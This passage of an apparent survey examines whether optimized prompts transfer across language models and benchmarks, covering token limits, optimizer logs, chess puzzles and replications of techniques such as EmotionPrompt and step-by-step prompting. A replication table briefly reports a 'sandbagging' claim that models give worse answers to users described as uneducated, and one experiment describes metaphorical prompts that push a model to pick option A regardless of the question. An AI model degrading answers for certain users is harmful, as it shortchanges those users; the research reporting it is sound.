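The step-by-step scores in that table are strangely low. Qwen3.5-27B gets 83.1% on GSM8K with step-by-step prompting, whereas *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model about a quarter of the size.

The most likely cause is that Batorski and colleagues stopped every output at 256 tokens. Huang and colleagues found that step-by-step answers to GSM8K questions from six open models averaged between 227 and 293 tokens, with four of the six models averaging above 256. A limit of 256 would cut off many such answers before the final line. Competition problems usually need longer solutions, so the limit should affect MATH500 more. OpenBookQA questions need little working, and the irrelevant prompts did not improve scores on them.

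Such a limit favours prompts that make the model write less. The burning-scroll prompt tells the model to keep its words minimal. The shared prompt for Qwen3.5-27B goes further by requiring a filter that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification". This is plainly an instruction to give a short answer, although it has nothing to do with mathematics or medicine and passes the banned-word filter.

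When the token limit allows longer answers, short ones tend to be less accurate. Huang and colleagues tested Chain-of-Draft, a prompt that instructs the model to write very short notes instead of full reasoning, on Qwen2.5-32B. It cut the average GSM8K answer from 277 tokens to 56 and accuracy from 94.4% to 86.4%. The irrelevant prompts might therefore score lower than step-by-step prompting under a higher limit. The low limit may also have reduced PromptWizard's scores, if its prompts called for careful working.

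Answer extraction is a less likely explanation. In a related experiment on GSM8K, Batorski and colleagues added the "Final Answer:" requirement to their handwritten prompts so that all outputs would be equally easy to read. If they did the same for the seven general methods, a missing marker would mostly result from the length limit.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody has rerun the comparison with a higher limit. It also lacks the most useful control, a plain request to answer briefly and finish with "Final answer:". If that prompt scored as well as the burning scroll prompt, the imagery would have no effect on the score.

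An experiment with gibberish suggests this would happen, at least on GPQA. The team searched for prompts made mostly of meaningless strings and a few English words. On Qwen3.5-27B, these scored 55.2%, compared with 54.4% for the coherent irrelevant prompts. In the printed example, the English consists of phrases such as "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more".

MuSR provides some evidence on the other side. With a prompt that contained only the formatting rule, the smallest model did little better than chance. Its accuracy rose substantially when the team added the parts that give the model a role, a voice and a duty. But the duty is to file the one card out of four that matches, and the paper notes that the four cards stand for the four answer options. This duty is closer to an instruction to choose one option than to irrelevant text.

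The same doubt applies to the paper's test of whether prompts are irrelevant. Batorski and colleagues converted the prompts and task descriptions into vectors and found the irrelevant prompts no closer to the tasks than random text. That comparison would not detect an instruction about length or choosing one item from several, because such an instruction concerns the form of the answer rather than the subject.

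Metaphors can convey instructions of this kind quite precisely. In another experiment, the team searched for metaphorical prompts that would make a model choose option A whatever the question. One described a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. On GPQA, such prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct command to pick the first answer. Metaphors worked much less well for ideas that are hard to express indirectly. They made the model answer GSM8K questions with prime numbers only 15.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a direct command.

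### Moving the irrelevant prompts

Batorski and colleagues tested whether the prompts found for OLMo-3-7B on three benchmarks transferred to others. The table gives the model's scores with these prompts and, for comparison, with the step-by-step prompt.

| Prompt | GSM8K | MATH500 | MedQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 77.0% | 29.0% | 39.5% | 46.0% |
| Found on GSM8K | 89.7% | 37.6% | 37.2% | 63.3% |
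| Found on MATH500 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 42.4% | 53.3% |
| Found on MedQA | 14.2% | 13.3% | 49.0% | 50.7% |

They conclude that the prompts generally transfer poorly, except between the two mathematics benchmarks. Most of the results in the table fit this conclusion. On MATH500 the GSM8K prompts kept nearly all of the gain, but on MedQA they scored slightly below step-by-step prompting. MuSR may be another exception, since the GSM8K prompts scored 63.3% there and MuSR's own prompts scored 66.0%, a difference of one or two questions out of 50.

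Accuracy with the MedQA prompts probably fell to 14.2% on GSM8K because they told the model to finish with a letter. Batorski and colleagues don't print those prompts, but the ones they print for three other multiple-choice benchmarks all include that instruction. A model that follows it on GSM8K gets the question wrong even if its arithmetic is right. Prompts found on GSM8K can't cause the reverse problem. The word "number" was banned, so they ask for an answer without specifying its form, which allows the model to answer with a letter. This would explain why accuracy fell so much more in one direction than the other, and it matches the 2022 experiment, where multiple-choice exemplars did badly on questions with numerical answers.

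The shared prompts are also some evidence against the claim that each prompt exploits a quirk of one model and one benchmark. The team found them by running a single search per model on a mixture of questions from all seven benchmarks. On Qwen3.5-27B, the shared prompt averaged 73.26%, compared with 73.24% for the seven separate prompts. If the gains depended on the quirks of each benchmark, one prompt should not have matched seven. A cause common to all the benchmarks, such as shorter answers, fits this result better. The shared prompt also avoids the clash of formats, because it requires a label if the question has options and a value if it doesn't.

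The shared prompt matched the separate prompts on average partly because its gains and losses cancelled out. It scored about 5 points higher than the separate prompt on MATH500 and 5 points lower on MMLU-Pro. On the three smaller models it averaged 2 to 4 points lower than the separate prompts, and on OLMo-3-7B it lost 14 points on MMLU-Pro. The team tested the shared prompt only on the seven benchmarks used in the search, so the result shows that one prompt can suit those seven but doesn't show that it would work on a new one. Repeating the search with each benchmark left out in turn would test that directly.

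### Patterns in optimizer logs

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) examined whether the same kind of prompt edit helps on some datasets and hurts on others. They used logs from three prompt optimizers run on five models and eleven benchmarks, and recorded the change in accuracy each time an optimizer revised a prompt. This gave 2,095 comparisons for the main analysis and 17,708 for a rougher check.

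GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on twelve features, such as clarity, redundant text, and instructions to monitor one's own reasoning. For each feature, Gong and Wen compared edits that raised the rating with edits that didn't. A simple comparison would be unfair, because optimizers make different edits to long prompts than to short ones, and at different stages of a search. So they estimated the probability $e(X_i)$ that edit $i$ would raise the feature, given the earlier prompt's length, number of exemplars, headroom, model, dataset and so on. They then weighted the edits by

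$$w_i = \frac{\bar P}{e(X_i)} \ \text{if the edit raised the feature}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1-\bar P}{1-e(X_i)} \ \text{if it did not},$$

where $\bar P$ is the overall share of edits that raised it. An edit that was unlikely in its circumstances counts for more, which makes the two groups more alike on everything in $X_i$. The result is the difference between the groups' weighted average changes in accuracy.

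They ran 60 such comparisons, one for each of twelve features in each of five groups of tasks. About three would fall below the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Eleven fell below it, and two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were in the group labelled sequential reasoning. Edits that added self-monitoring instructions were associated with accuracy changes 6.2 points higher than those of other edits, and edits that added redundant text with changes 6.0 points lower.

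Both results come from a single dataset, Last Letters, so they don't establish anything about sequential tasks in general. The finding on redundant text also fits poorly with a check that did not use GPT-4o's ratings. Gong and Wen use a prompt's word count as a proxy for redundant text, but on the same dataset, edits that lengthened the prompt were associated with score changes 9.7 points better. Perhaps GPT-4o's ratings reflected something other than length. Only 7 of the 19 correlations they expected between those ratings and simple text measures appeared in the data.

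In a separate analysis of the inserted phrases, two more associations survived correction. Reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with losses of 10.3 points on arithmetic, and requests to be brief or simple with losses of 8.3 points on logic tasks. The arithmetic result depends mostly on 64 edits to MultiArith prompts, where the unadjusted loss was 27.7 points. On GSM8K it was 1.9 points, from only 14 edits. The models already got about 97% of the arithmetic questions right, so the loss of almost 28 points probably came from unreadable answers rather than worse arithmetic, though the paper doesn't examine this.

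No one can tell from the logs whether any of these edits caused the change in accuracy, because optimizers usually change several things at once. They may also add reminders when a prompt is already performing badly, in which case the reminders would be correlated with poor results even if they did no harm. Gong and Wen acknowledge this and describe their results as associations.

The researchers measured each change in accuracy only on the dataset for which the optimizer was revising the prompt. Their logs could therefore show that one kind of edit suits some datasets better than others, but not that a particular prompt loses its gain on another dataset. Yet the paper's abstract presents failure to transfer as the problem to be explained.

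The patterns are weak even as a guide to which edits suit which tasks. Task type explained only 0.3% of the variation in gains once headroom was taken into account. Gong and Wen also combined the associations into a score and used it to predict how optimization would go on task types left out of the analysis, but the predictions were worse than guessing. With only five task types, this is not strong evidence against choosing edits by task type, but it doesn't support doing so either.

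## Tests on other models

To test for model overfitting, a researcher keeps the prompt and dataset fixed and changes the model. The prompt's score on the new model can be compared with that model's score using a plain prompt or its own best prompt. The first comparison helps someone decide whether to keep a prompt they have already tuned, and the second helps someone decide whether to search for a new one. A transferred prompt can easily beat the plain prompt and still fall far short of the new model's own best. Most studies emphasize one comparison, so their conclusions can seem contradictory even when their data are compatible.

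### Both comparisons on one model

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide data for both in *No Loss, No Gain*. They used an optimizer called GRACE to tune prompts on DeepSeek-V3 for five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They then ran those prompts unchanged on Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They also ran GRACE directly on GPT-4.1, which gives an estimate of the best prompts for that model.

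| Task (accuracy of GPT-4.1) | Plain prompt | Tuned on DeepSeek-V3 | Tuned on GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.0% | 52.0% | 94.5% |
| Translation errors | 72.9% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Sarcasm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Film recommendation | 75.0% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| Average | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

The transferred prompts gained 5.9 points on average, so they were worth keeping over the plain prompt. But GPT-4.1 could have gained at least 19.5 points, and the transferred prompts achieved less than a third of that.

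The share varied a lot between tasks. On film recommendation, the transferred prompt gained 17 of the 22 available points. On geometric shapes, where the model must name the figure that a string of drawing commands produces, it gained only 9 of 51.5. That task accounts for nearly two thirds of the total shortfall. On reasoning about beliefs, GPT-4.1 got 18 more of the 400 questions wrong with the transferred prompt than with the plain one, even though tuning the prompt on GPT-4.1 itself raised the score by 9.5 points.

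The same GRACE prompts raised scores by 7.2 points on Llama-3.3-70B and 16.7 on DeepSeek-V3. Prompts from another optimizer, PromptAgent, raised scores by 12.0 points on DeepSeek-V3 but only about 2 on each of the other models. GRACE periodically rewrites its prompts in shorter and more general terms, which may be why more of its gain carried over to them.

### Prompts tuned for coding problems

Wang and colleagues, whose definition of model drifting appeared earlier, mainly compare a transferred prompt with the target model's own best prompt. Their main example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They tuned a prompt for each of several models and then swapped the prompts between models.

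GPT-5 solved 99.39% of the problems with the prompt tuned on it, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.70% with the same prompt. Llama solved 79.47% with its own best prompt, which is 10.8 points higher, or about 18 more problems. GPT-5 solved 96.95% with Llama's prompt, which is 2.4 points lower than with its own, or four fewer problems. GPT-5 solved nearly every problem with either prompt, which left little room for a difference, so its smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that Llama's prompt transfers better.

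The 10.8 points are a missed improvement and not a loss. With the default prompt, Llama also solved 68.70%, so the prompt tuned on GPT-5 did it neither good nor harm. (The two scores agree to the second decimal, which over three runs means exactly 338 correct programs out of 492 both times. That may be a coincidence, or the same runs may appear in two places.)

In a second example, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a prompt they describe as engineered for GPT-4o. With it, o3 solved 92.27%, compared with 98.37% with its own tuned prompt. But another of their tables lists the same 92.27% for a prompt that they say "can also be viewed as a default prompt". The difference therefore measures how much tuning helps o3, and doesn't show that a prompt tuned on GPT-4o fails to transfer.

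The targets' own prompts also had an advantage. The searches used 50 questions, and HumanEval has only 164, so some of the questions used for tuning apparently also counted towards the final score. If so, overfitting to those questions would raise the target's own best score and widen the shortfall. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, since a search with only five questions also improved Llama's score substantially.

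Prompts did not carry over reliably within a model family either. When Wang and colleagues moved prompts between larger and smaller versions of Llama and Qwen, accuracy on xCodeEval, a set of 106 harder programming problems, fell by as much as 50% to 70% relative to accuracy with the receiving model's own prompt. The evidence is weaker than these percentages make it look. Llama-3.1-70B solves only about a fifth of the problems with the default prompt, and a smaller model presumably solves fewer, so halving the smaller model's score could mean a difference of only a few problems.

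They also compared a transferred prompt with the target model's default prompt on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which has 80 tasks done at a computer's command line. Tuning the prompt for GPT-4o raised its result from 12 tasks to 15, but o3 did no better with the tuned prompt than with the default one. GPT-4o's gain of three tasks is small enough to be luck, in which case there was no real improvement to transfer.

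### Forty-nine transfers on chess puzzles

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested whether transferred prompts beat plain ones across more models. They used 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for tuning and half for testing. The model receives a position as text and a list of the legal moves, and returns one move in a fixed format. It solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the reference solution, which has up to five moves.

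Every model started with the same instruction to find the single best move. Six optimizers then tried to improve on it, with three runs each. One of them kept the instruction unchanged and only added exemplars, taken from puzzles the model had solved correctly.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best average from any optimizer | Plain prompt with solved puzzles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
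| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | no improvement | 23.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% | 28.9% |

The team tested transfer among eight models by running each model's highest-scoring prompt on the other seven. The exception was GPT-5.6 Luna, which served only as a target because its best prompt was the plain one. Of the 49 pairs of prompt and target, 31 scored above the target's plain prompt, 16 below it and two the same.

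This count overstates how dependably the prompts transferred. Some of the gains are tiny, including one of 0.18 points, or a single puzzle. Seven of the 31 gains come from one prompt, tuned on Jev 1.13, a system that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text. That prompt improved all seven other models, by up to 3.1 points. The remaining prompts produced 24 gains and 16 losses, a split that would occur fairly often by chance.

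The prompt tuned on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. Its examples are a likely reason. Adding solved puzzles as examples raised Flash Lite's score by 6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by more than 8, and the optimizer that worked best on Flash Lite wrote prompts that were about 78% examples. Repeating the transfer test without the examples would show whether they caused the losses. Optimizers can also have opposite effects on two models when no prompt is transferred, as they did with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova Lite on HelpSteer2.

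In a few cases, the transferred prompt beat the prompts optimized on the target model. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles with Jev's prompt and an average of 16.3% with prompts from its own best optimizer. The difference is only about seven puzzles, but it suggests that the searches on DeepSeek had not found its best prompt. The headroom implied by the table is therefore probably too low for at least some models.

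Lesort and colleagues also tested whether prompts tuned on puzzles improved actual play, this time keeping the model the same. Three models made at most ten moves each from ten starting positions against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's preferred one, in hundredths of a pawn. The average gap fell slightly for all three models, for example from 56.0 to 52.7 for Flash Lite, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

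The test could easily have missed an improvement in the two weaker players, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8 27B, because a few disastrous moves dominated their averages. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek's average error was 4,608, but its median error was 47. With the tuned prompts, the median error fell from 47 to 33 for DeepSeek and from 71 to 48 for Qwen3.8 27B, and both models were checkmated less often. Flash Lite's median error stayed at 8.

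### Language inference and shortened prompts

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found no average benefit from transferring prompts between models. Their paper, *Surrogate Fidelity*, mainly studies when an open model can help explain the behaviour of a closed one, but it includes a large transfer test. They used GEPA to tune a prompt for each of eleven models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families, then gave every model the prompts tuned on the other ten. The task was to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The 400 questions came from the hardest part of ANLI, a dataset designed to mislead language models.

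Across the 110 combinations, accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower than with the target model's plain prompt. The effect of moving a prompt from one model to another did not predict the effect of the reverse move.

A difference of 1.4 points would mean little for a single pair of models. The target model gave the same answer with the transferred prompt as with the plain one on about 90% of questions, which implies a standard error of up to 1.5 points for each comparison. The average over all pairs is better evidence that these prompts did not help other models. However, each search ran for only 20 steps of 20 questions, so the prompts may not have been strongly tuned.

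Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, report more successful transfers, but their prompts had to meet a much easier requirement. They started with a few-shot prompt that shows a model how to turn requests for Python programs into logical expressions. They then used a program to delete pieces of the examples, keeping a deletion only if the model still produced the expected expressions for two test inputs on two separate checks.

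On average, 65% of the exemplar text was unnecessary for six open models, with individual runs ranging from 38% to 87%. The shortened prompts kept most of the labels and logical notation but dropped most of the explanatory prose. Some models' shortened prompts also worked well on other models, and some models could use the shortened prompts of most others.

These shortened prompts only had to convey the form of the output, not raise the target's accuracy, and a bare set of labels and symbols may convey that form to many models. A prompt that helps by correcting one model's typical mistakes is less likely to help another model.

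### A terse prompt that helped Phi and hurt Qwen

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, examined a prompt that had opposite effects on two models. They compared ordinary step-by-step prompting with Chain of Draft, the terse prompt mentioned earlier, which here allows at most five words per reasoning step. Five small open models answered the same 120 questions from GSM8K and MATH. The table gives the results for three of the models.

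| Model | Right with step-by-step prompt | Right with Chain of Draft | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini Reasoning | 83 | 98 | 20 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 | 56 | 5 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69 | 60 | 15 | 24 |

Gemma 3 4B fell from 84 right answers to 61, and Mistral 7B, which could barely do the task, fell from 12 to 11. Phi was the only one of the five models to gain. Someone who tuned the prompt on Phi would have adopted Chain of Draft and then lost more than a quarter of the questions on moving to Qwen.

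To find out why Phi benefited, Zhang and Zhang recorded whether each answer ended normally or hit the output limit. Their detailed results are for a similar prompt, which asks for at most three short lines of reasoning. On 60 of the same questions, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, Phi got 28 right with a full step-by-step prompt and 40 with this concise one. The next table groups the questions by how the two answers ended.

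| Full answer → concise answer | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off → finished | 13 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut off → cut off | 21 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Finished → finished | 26 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| Finished → cut off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall change in accuracy, $\delta$, is the sum of each row's contribution:

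$$\delta = \sum_z w(z)\,\mu(z)$$

Here $w(z)$ is the share of questions in row $z$, and $\mu(z)$ is the average change in correctness on them, counting a newly right answer as 1 and a newly wrong one as −1. The first row contributes $\frac{13}{60} \times \frac{12}{13} = 0.20$, and the others contribute nothing. The whole 20-point gain therefore comes from questions where the full answer hit the limit and the concise one didn't.

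Brevity may still have affected the reasoning itself. On the 26 questions where both answers finished, Phi got 25 right with the full prompt, which left almost no room for improvement. On the 13 questions in the first row, the concise prompt may have led Phi to a better method as well as a shorter answer. A more direct test is to raise the limit.

Zhang and Zhang did this with 60 new questions, running the two prompts three times at each limit. Phi's average gain from the concise prompt was 18.3 points at 2,048 tokens and 6.7 at 4,096, so doubling the limit removed almost two thirds of it. The limit had less effect on Chain of Draft's gain, which was 10 to 12 points at 2,048 tokens and 8 to 12 at 4,096. These ranges allow for a few answers lost to technical failures. The output limit is a good explanation for much of the concise prompt's gain, but a less certain one for Phi's jump from 83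 to 98, which came at the higher limit.

The scoring script also exaggerated the gain. In the first run on the new questions at 2,048 tokens, it counted 37 right answers with the full prompt and 45 with the concise one. But the script could credit a number from the middle of unfinished reasoning or miss a correct final answer. One author, who couldn't see which prompt had produced each answer, therefore checked labels that an AI system had drafted. By this count, Phi gave the right final answer 44 times with the full prompt and 48 times with the concise one. The gain fell from 13.3 points to 6.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

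Another experiment kept the full prompt and the total limit of 2,048 tokens but reserved the last 128 tokens for an answer. If Phi was still reasoning when it reached that point, the program ended the reasoning and made it answer. In these runs, Phi got 38 of the 60 questions right with the full prompt, 41 with the concise prompt, and 50 with the full prompt and a reserved answer. When the prompt also warned Phi about the limit, it got 51 right. The advantage over the concise prompt was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but a researcher could clearly improve Phi's score without asking it to reason tersely.

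Output lengths may explain why Qwen reacted so differently. Qwen followed the concise prompt so strictly that it typically gave only a final answer with no working. Its median answer was about four tokens long, and its accuracy fell by more than 50 points. Phi largely ignored the instruction. Its median answer was about 940 tokens long, and none of its outputs kept to three lines, but it still wrote less than before, which helped it finish in time.

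A higher output limit can't fix Qwen's loss, because Qwen's outputs were far below the limit. The limit could matter when a prompt chosen on Qwen is moved to Phi. A prompt that encourages long working would suit Qwen, but on Phi it could use up the available tokens before the answer appeared.

### Why the studies disagree

Whether tuned prompts improve another model's scores can depend on the baseline. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 averaged 80.2% with prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 74.3% with plain prompts. But it averaged 83.5% with standard few-shot chain-of-thought prompts, which predate both models.

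Whether a transfer succeeds can also depend on how success is measured. Wang and colleagues tuned prompts on GPT-4o for TravelPlanner, a set of 180 trip-planning tasks, and then used them with o3. With the default prompts, o3 produced a fully acceptable plan for three tasks, and with the transferred prompts it did so for one. But the transferred prompts raised the share of tasks with a complete plan from 59% to 83%, and o3's plans met all of the user's explicit requirements 27% of the time, up from 11%. Most of these plans still failed because they broke common-sense constraints that the user had not stated.

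Output limits account for part of the disagreement, as Phi's results show, but models also differed in tests where cut-off answers were unlikely to matter. Lesort and colleagues set their limits after preliminary runs so that answers would not be cut off. Chlenski and colleagues took the answer from the probabilities of the first token, so there was no written reasoning to cut off.

The remaining differences presumably come from the models and their training. Wang and colleagues suggest several causes, including the training text, the way a model divides text into tokens, the markers that separate parts of a conversation, and the human feedback that shapes its answers. Llama 3, for instance, has a special marker for using tools that GPT models lack. Any of these could plausibly make a prompt suit one model better than another, but comparing finished models from different companies can't show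 which ones are responsible.

Results from Chlenski and colleagues suggest that even closely related models react differently to a new prompt. They gave eleven models the same ten alternative prompts and measured how much each prompt shifted a model's preference between answers on every question. On average, one model's shifts accounted for only about 9% of the variation in another's. The figure was also about 9% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, even though, when both used the same prompt, either model's preferences accounted for 84% of the variation in the other's. A new prompt can therefore shift two models' preferences on different questions even if they agree on most answers, so agreement between models is a poor guide to whether a prompt tuned on one will help the other.

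## Replications of published prompting techniques on later models

Some prompting techniques became famous because one paper reported a large gain, and people then kept using them on later models. Retesting them on newer models is another check for model overfitting, but the results are harder to interpret because the new team usually changes the questions, the plain prompt and the scoring along with the model. Most retests have found much smaller gains than the original papers reported, for reasons that vary by technique.

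### Five techniques retested in 2024

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested five published claims on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They used 150 questions from each of five benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, ScienceQA (school science), NumGLUE (problems involving arithmetic) and cognitive reflection tests (trick questions from psychology). They manually selected the questions to avoid faulty ones and manually checked the automatic scoring.

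| Technique | What it adds to the question | Original claim | Average change in accuracy in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | "Let's think step by step" | gains of up to 61 points on arithmetic | 0 points |
| ExpertPrompting | a description of the model as an expert | a model judge preferred the new answers 48.5% of the time | +1 |
| EmotionPrompt | a phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | a relative gain of 115% on BIG-Bench | +1 |
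| Re-Reading | the question a second time | average gains of 2.5 to 2.9 points | a significant gain on the two Llama 3 models only |
| Sandbagging | a biography of a very educated or very uneducated user | worse answers for the uneducated user | −1 with either biography |

(Sandbagging is a claim about how models treat users, not a way to improve their answers.)

The averages for step-by-step prompting are based on 4,500 answers per prompt, enough to rule out gains close to the original ones on these questions. Results for a single model on a single benchmark are much less certain. With step-by-step prompting, Llama 3 70B scored 8.7 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 11.3 points lower on StrategyQA. Only the loss was statistically significant, and we would expect one or two significant results by chance among 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

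The test was also too small to show whether Re-Reading still works on the other four models. Claude 3 Opus gained 2 points, and the published statistics imply a standard error of about 1.8. A true gain of 2.7 points, the gain the original paper reported for GPT models, would therefore fail to reach significance about two times in three. Comparing the two answers to each question would have been more sensitive, but the published figures suggest the team treated them as independent.

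ExpertPrompting is barely a replication. The original paper measured which answer a judge preferred, and a judge can prefer a longer or more confident answer that is no more accurate.

### Emotional and polite phrases

EmotionPrompt's headline figure looks smaller on closer inspection, even for the models it was first tested on. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added eleven phrases to the prompts for 21 BIG-Bench tasks and tested the prompts on six models. They started with prompts written by people and prompts generated by the optimizer APE. They used a scale on which random guessing scores 0 and a human expert scores 100.

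| Starting prompt | No phrase | Average of the eleven phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Written by APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The best phrase raised the first score by 17% and the second by 213%, which average to 115%. The headline figure almost certainly comes from this calculation, since the same steps reproduce the paper's other headline figure, a gain of 8.00% on a set of simpler tasks.

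Vaugrante and colleagues averaged over the phrases and used only the prompts written by people, which gives a gain of 4.42%, or less than half a point on the 100-point scale. Picking the best phrase explains only part of the difference. If they had averaged over the phrases but also kept APE's prompts, the gain would still have been about 61%. The rest of the difference comes from APE's prompts, which scored so low that a gain of a few points more than doubled their score. Even with the best phrase, APE's prompts scored lower than the human-written prompts did with no phrase.

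Vaugrante and colleagues chose a phrase at random for each question, so their experiment measured the average effect of the phrases rather than that of the best one. Their statistically insignificant gain of 1 point is therefore consistent with the original data.

Tests of politeness on a harder benchmark gave similar results. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. Changing "Please answer the following question" to "I order you to answer the following question" did not significantly change GPT-4o's results over the whole set. GPT-4o mini answered 6.6 percentage points more of the questions correctly in a majority of attempts with the polite version, but the difference was not significant at stricter thresholds for counting a question as correct.

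On some individual questions, however, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by about 60 points between the two wordings. "Please" did better on some of these questions, and the order did better on others. Someone who compared the wordings on ten questions could easily have found a large effect in either direction.

The format instruction had a clearer effect. When the team removed it, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 points. The share it answered correctly in most attempts hardly changed, so the instruction made the answers more consistent.

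### Why step-by-step prompting stopped helping

The result for step-by-step prompting has two possible explanations: the new test differed from the old one, or newer models write out their reasoning without being asked. Selection can't explain it, because the original gain was far too large to be luck. All three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
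|---|---|
| The original team selected a lucky result | The original model gains less from the same prompt on new questions of the same kind |
| The new test differs | The original model also loses its gain under the new questions, plain prompt and scoring |
| Newer models already reason unprompted | A newer model gains again when the plain prompt stops it from writing out its reasoning |

Vaugrante and colleagues collected none of these data for step-by-step prompting. Their plain prompt only told the model to solve the task and put the answer after a marker, so the model could still reason first. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters with this prompt and 931 with the step-by-step one, but its accuracy was practically the same with both. That fits the third explanation. However, GPT-3.5 often did not reason unless told to, and step-by-step prompting did not significantly improve its accuracy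 either.

The choice of questions may explain the GPT-3.5 result, since the sentence had not really helped on two of the five benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, even in 2022. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, found the same pattern more widely. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic, but by only 0.7 on everything else.

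Sprague and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, on 14 models and 20 datasets. Their plain prompt told the model to answer immediately, and they checked that the answer came early in the output. Compared with this prompt, chain-of-thought prompting still helped models from 2024 a great deal on arithmetic, by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but helped little or not at all on CommonsenseQA. On StrategyQA, ten of the 14 models gained significantly, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues found no significant average gain. The different plain prompts are a likely reason, though the two teams also used different models and questions.

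The most direct test of the third explanation is *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, late 2026), which compared step-by-step prompting with two kinds of direct answer. For a *requested* answer, the researchers asked the model to give only its final answer. For a *forced* answer, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

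One study tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, about half of them released before 2025. Although the prompt asked for the answer alone, 43% of the answers on GSM8K were longer than 16 tokens. In a sample of these longer answers, 63% contained a reasoning step, as judged by a language model.

The team also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. The table gives its gains from step-by-step prompting on three benchmarks.

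| Benchmark | Requested answers longer than 16 tokens | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 |

Written reasoning still raises this model's MATH-500 score by 16 points, but the model gets most of that gain even when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply and cutting it off can also change how it answers in other ways. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither kind of direct answer isolates the effect of reasoning.

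One of their variations, which left out any instruction about showing work, is similar to the plain prompt in the 2024 replication. With that variation, nearly every GSM8K answer from the 29 models ran past 16 tokens. So the third explanation probably accounts for much of the missing gain on the arithmetic questions, and the choice of benchmarks for much of the rest. Confirming this would require rerunning the 2024 questions with forced answers.

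### Worked examples and newer models

Worked exemplars beat the zero-shot step-by-step instruction on arithmetic in 2022, but they have done worse on later models. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) mainly studies how emotional wording in a question affects accuracy, but it also compares prompts on the original wording. On 400 GSM8K questions, twelve open models averaged 80.9% with a zero-shot step-by-step instruction, 78.6% with a plain prompt and 74.9% with eight worked exemplars.

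All twelve models did worse with the exemplars than with the instruction. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, lost 14.5 points, while the two largest, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points each. On ARC-Challenge, the average was almost the same with either prompt (85.0% and 85.5%).

Dokme and colleagues suggest that simple examples constrain how the model reasons. Some of the loss may instead come from answer extraction. Their step-by-step prompt included an instruction to put the answer after a marker, but with the few-shot prompt, the model had to infer this from the examples.

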